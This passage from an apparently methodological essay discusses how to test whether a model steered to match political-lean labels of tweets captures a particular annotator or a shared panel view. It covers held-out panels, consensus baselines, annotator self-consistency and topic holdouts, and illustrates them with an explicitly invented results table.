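The evidence has to come from people who took no part in the fitting. A researcher could fit the model to one politically balanced panel, then measure its net lean against a second panel, recruited separately and given the same instructions. If the lean shrinks against both, the correction has probably captured something the panels share. The party of each tweet's author could serve as a further check. Xia and colleagues report neither test. They also do not report net lean or reversal rates after steering, so we cannot tell from their gains in accuracy and macro-F1 how far the models'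 remaining errors lean left or right.

### When it makes sense to match one annotator

Matching an annotator is a legitimate aim if the researcher says who the annotator is. For example, an expert on Congress might label 1,000 tweets and want a model to label another 50,000 the same way. The expert's politics and definitions are then part of what the model should learn. The researcher can claim that the model predicts this expert's labels, which others can test, without claiming that the labels are neutral.

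The test tweets should come from the same annotator but not be used for training or choosing the settings. Near-identical tweets should stay on the same side of the split, since memorizing one would reveal the other's label. The model should beat a baseline that always predicts the annotator's most common label on each facet, as well as a version of the correction with constants but no weights.

To show that it has learned something personal, the model should also beat models fitted to other people and to the consensus. Suppose two annotators, A and B, label the same tweets, and the researcher gets these invented results on new tweets:

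| Model fitted to | Matches A's labels | Matches B's labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 74% | 66% |
| B | 67% | 75% |
| Consensus of many annotators | 73% | 73% |

A's model predicts A's labels seven points better than B's model does, but only one point better than the consensus model does. With 300 test tweets, each percentage would have a margin of error of about five points, so the one-point gain would be weak evidence that the personal model was worth the effort. Xia and colleagues' method needs this comparison with a consensus model before anyone can call it annotator-specific.

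The annotator should label some tweets twice, several weeks apart, because people do not always give the same answer twice. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators were inconsistent about 25% of the time across four language tasks. At that rate, even the best possible model could match an annotator only 75% to 85% of the time on a task with two labels (our calculation). A model that scores 78% may therefore already be close to the best possible score.

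Finally, the researcher should leave whole topics out of the training data and test the model on them. A model trained on an annotator's abortion tweets may learn that the annotator usually labels them Left, but that would not help it predict how the same person would label tweets on Ukraine. Liu and colleagues' classifiers did much worse on topics missing from their training data, and a model trained on one annotator would have far fewer labels to learn from.
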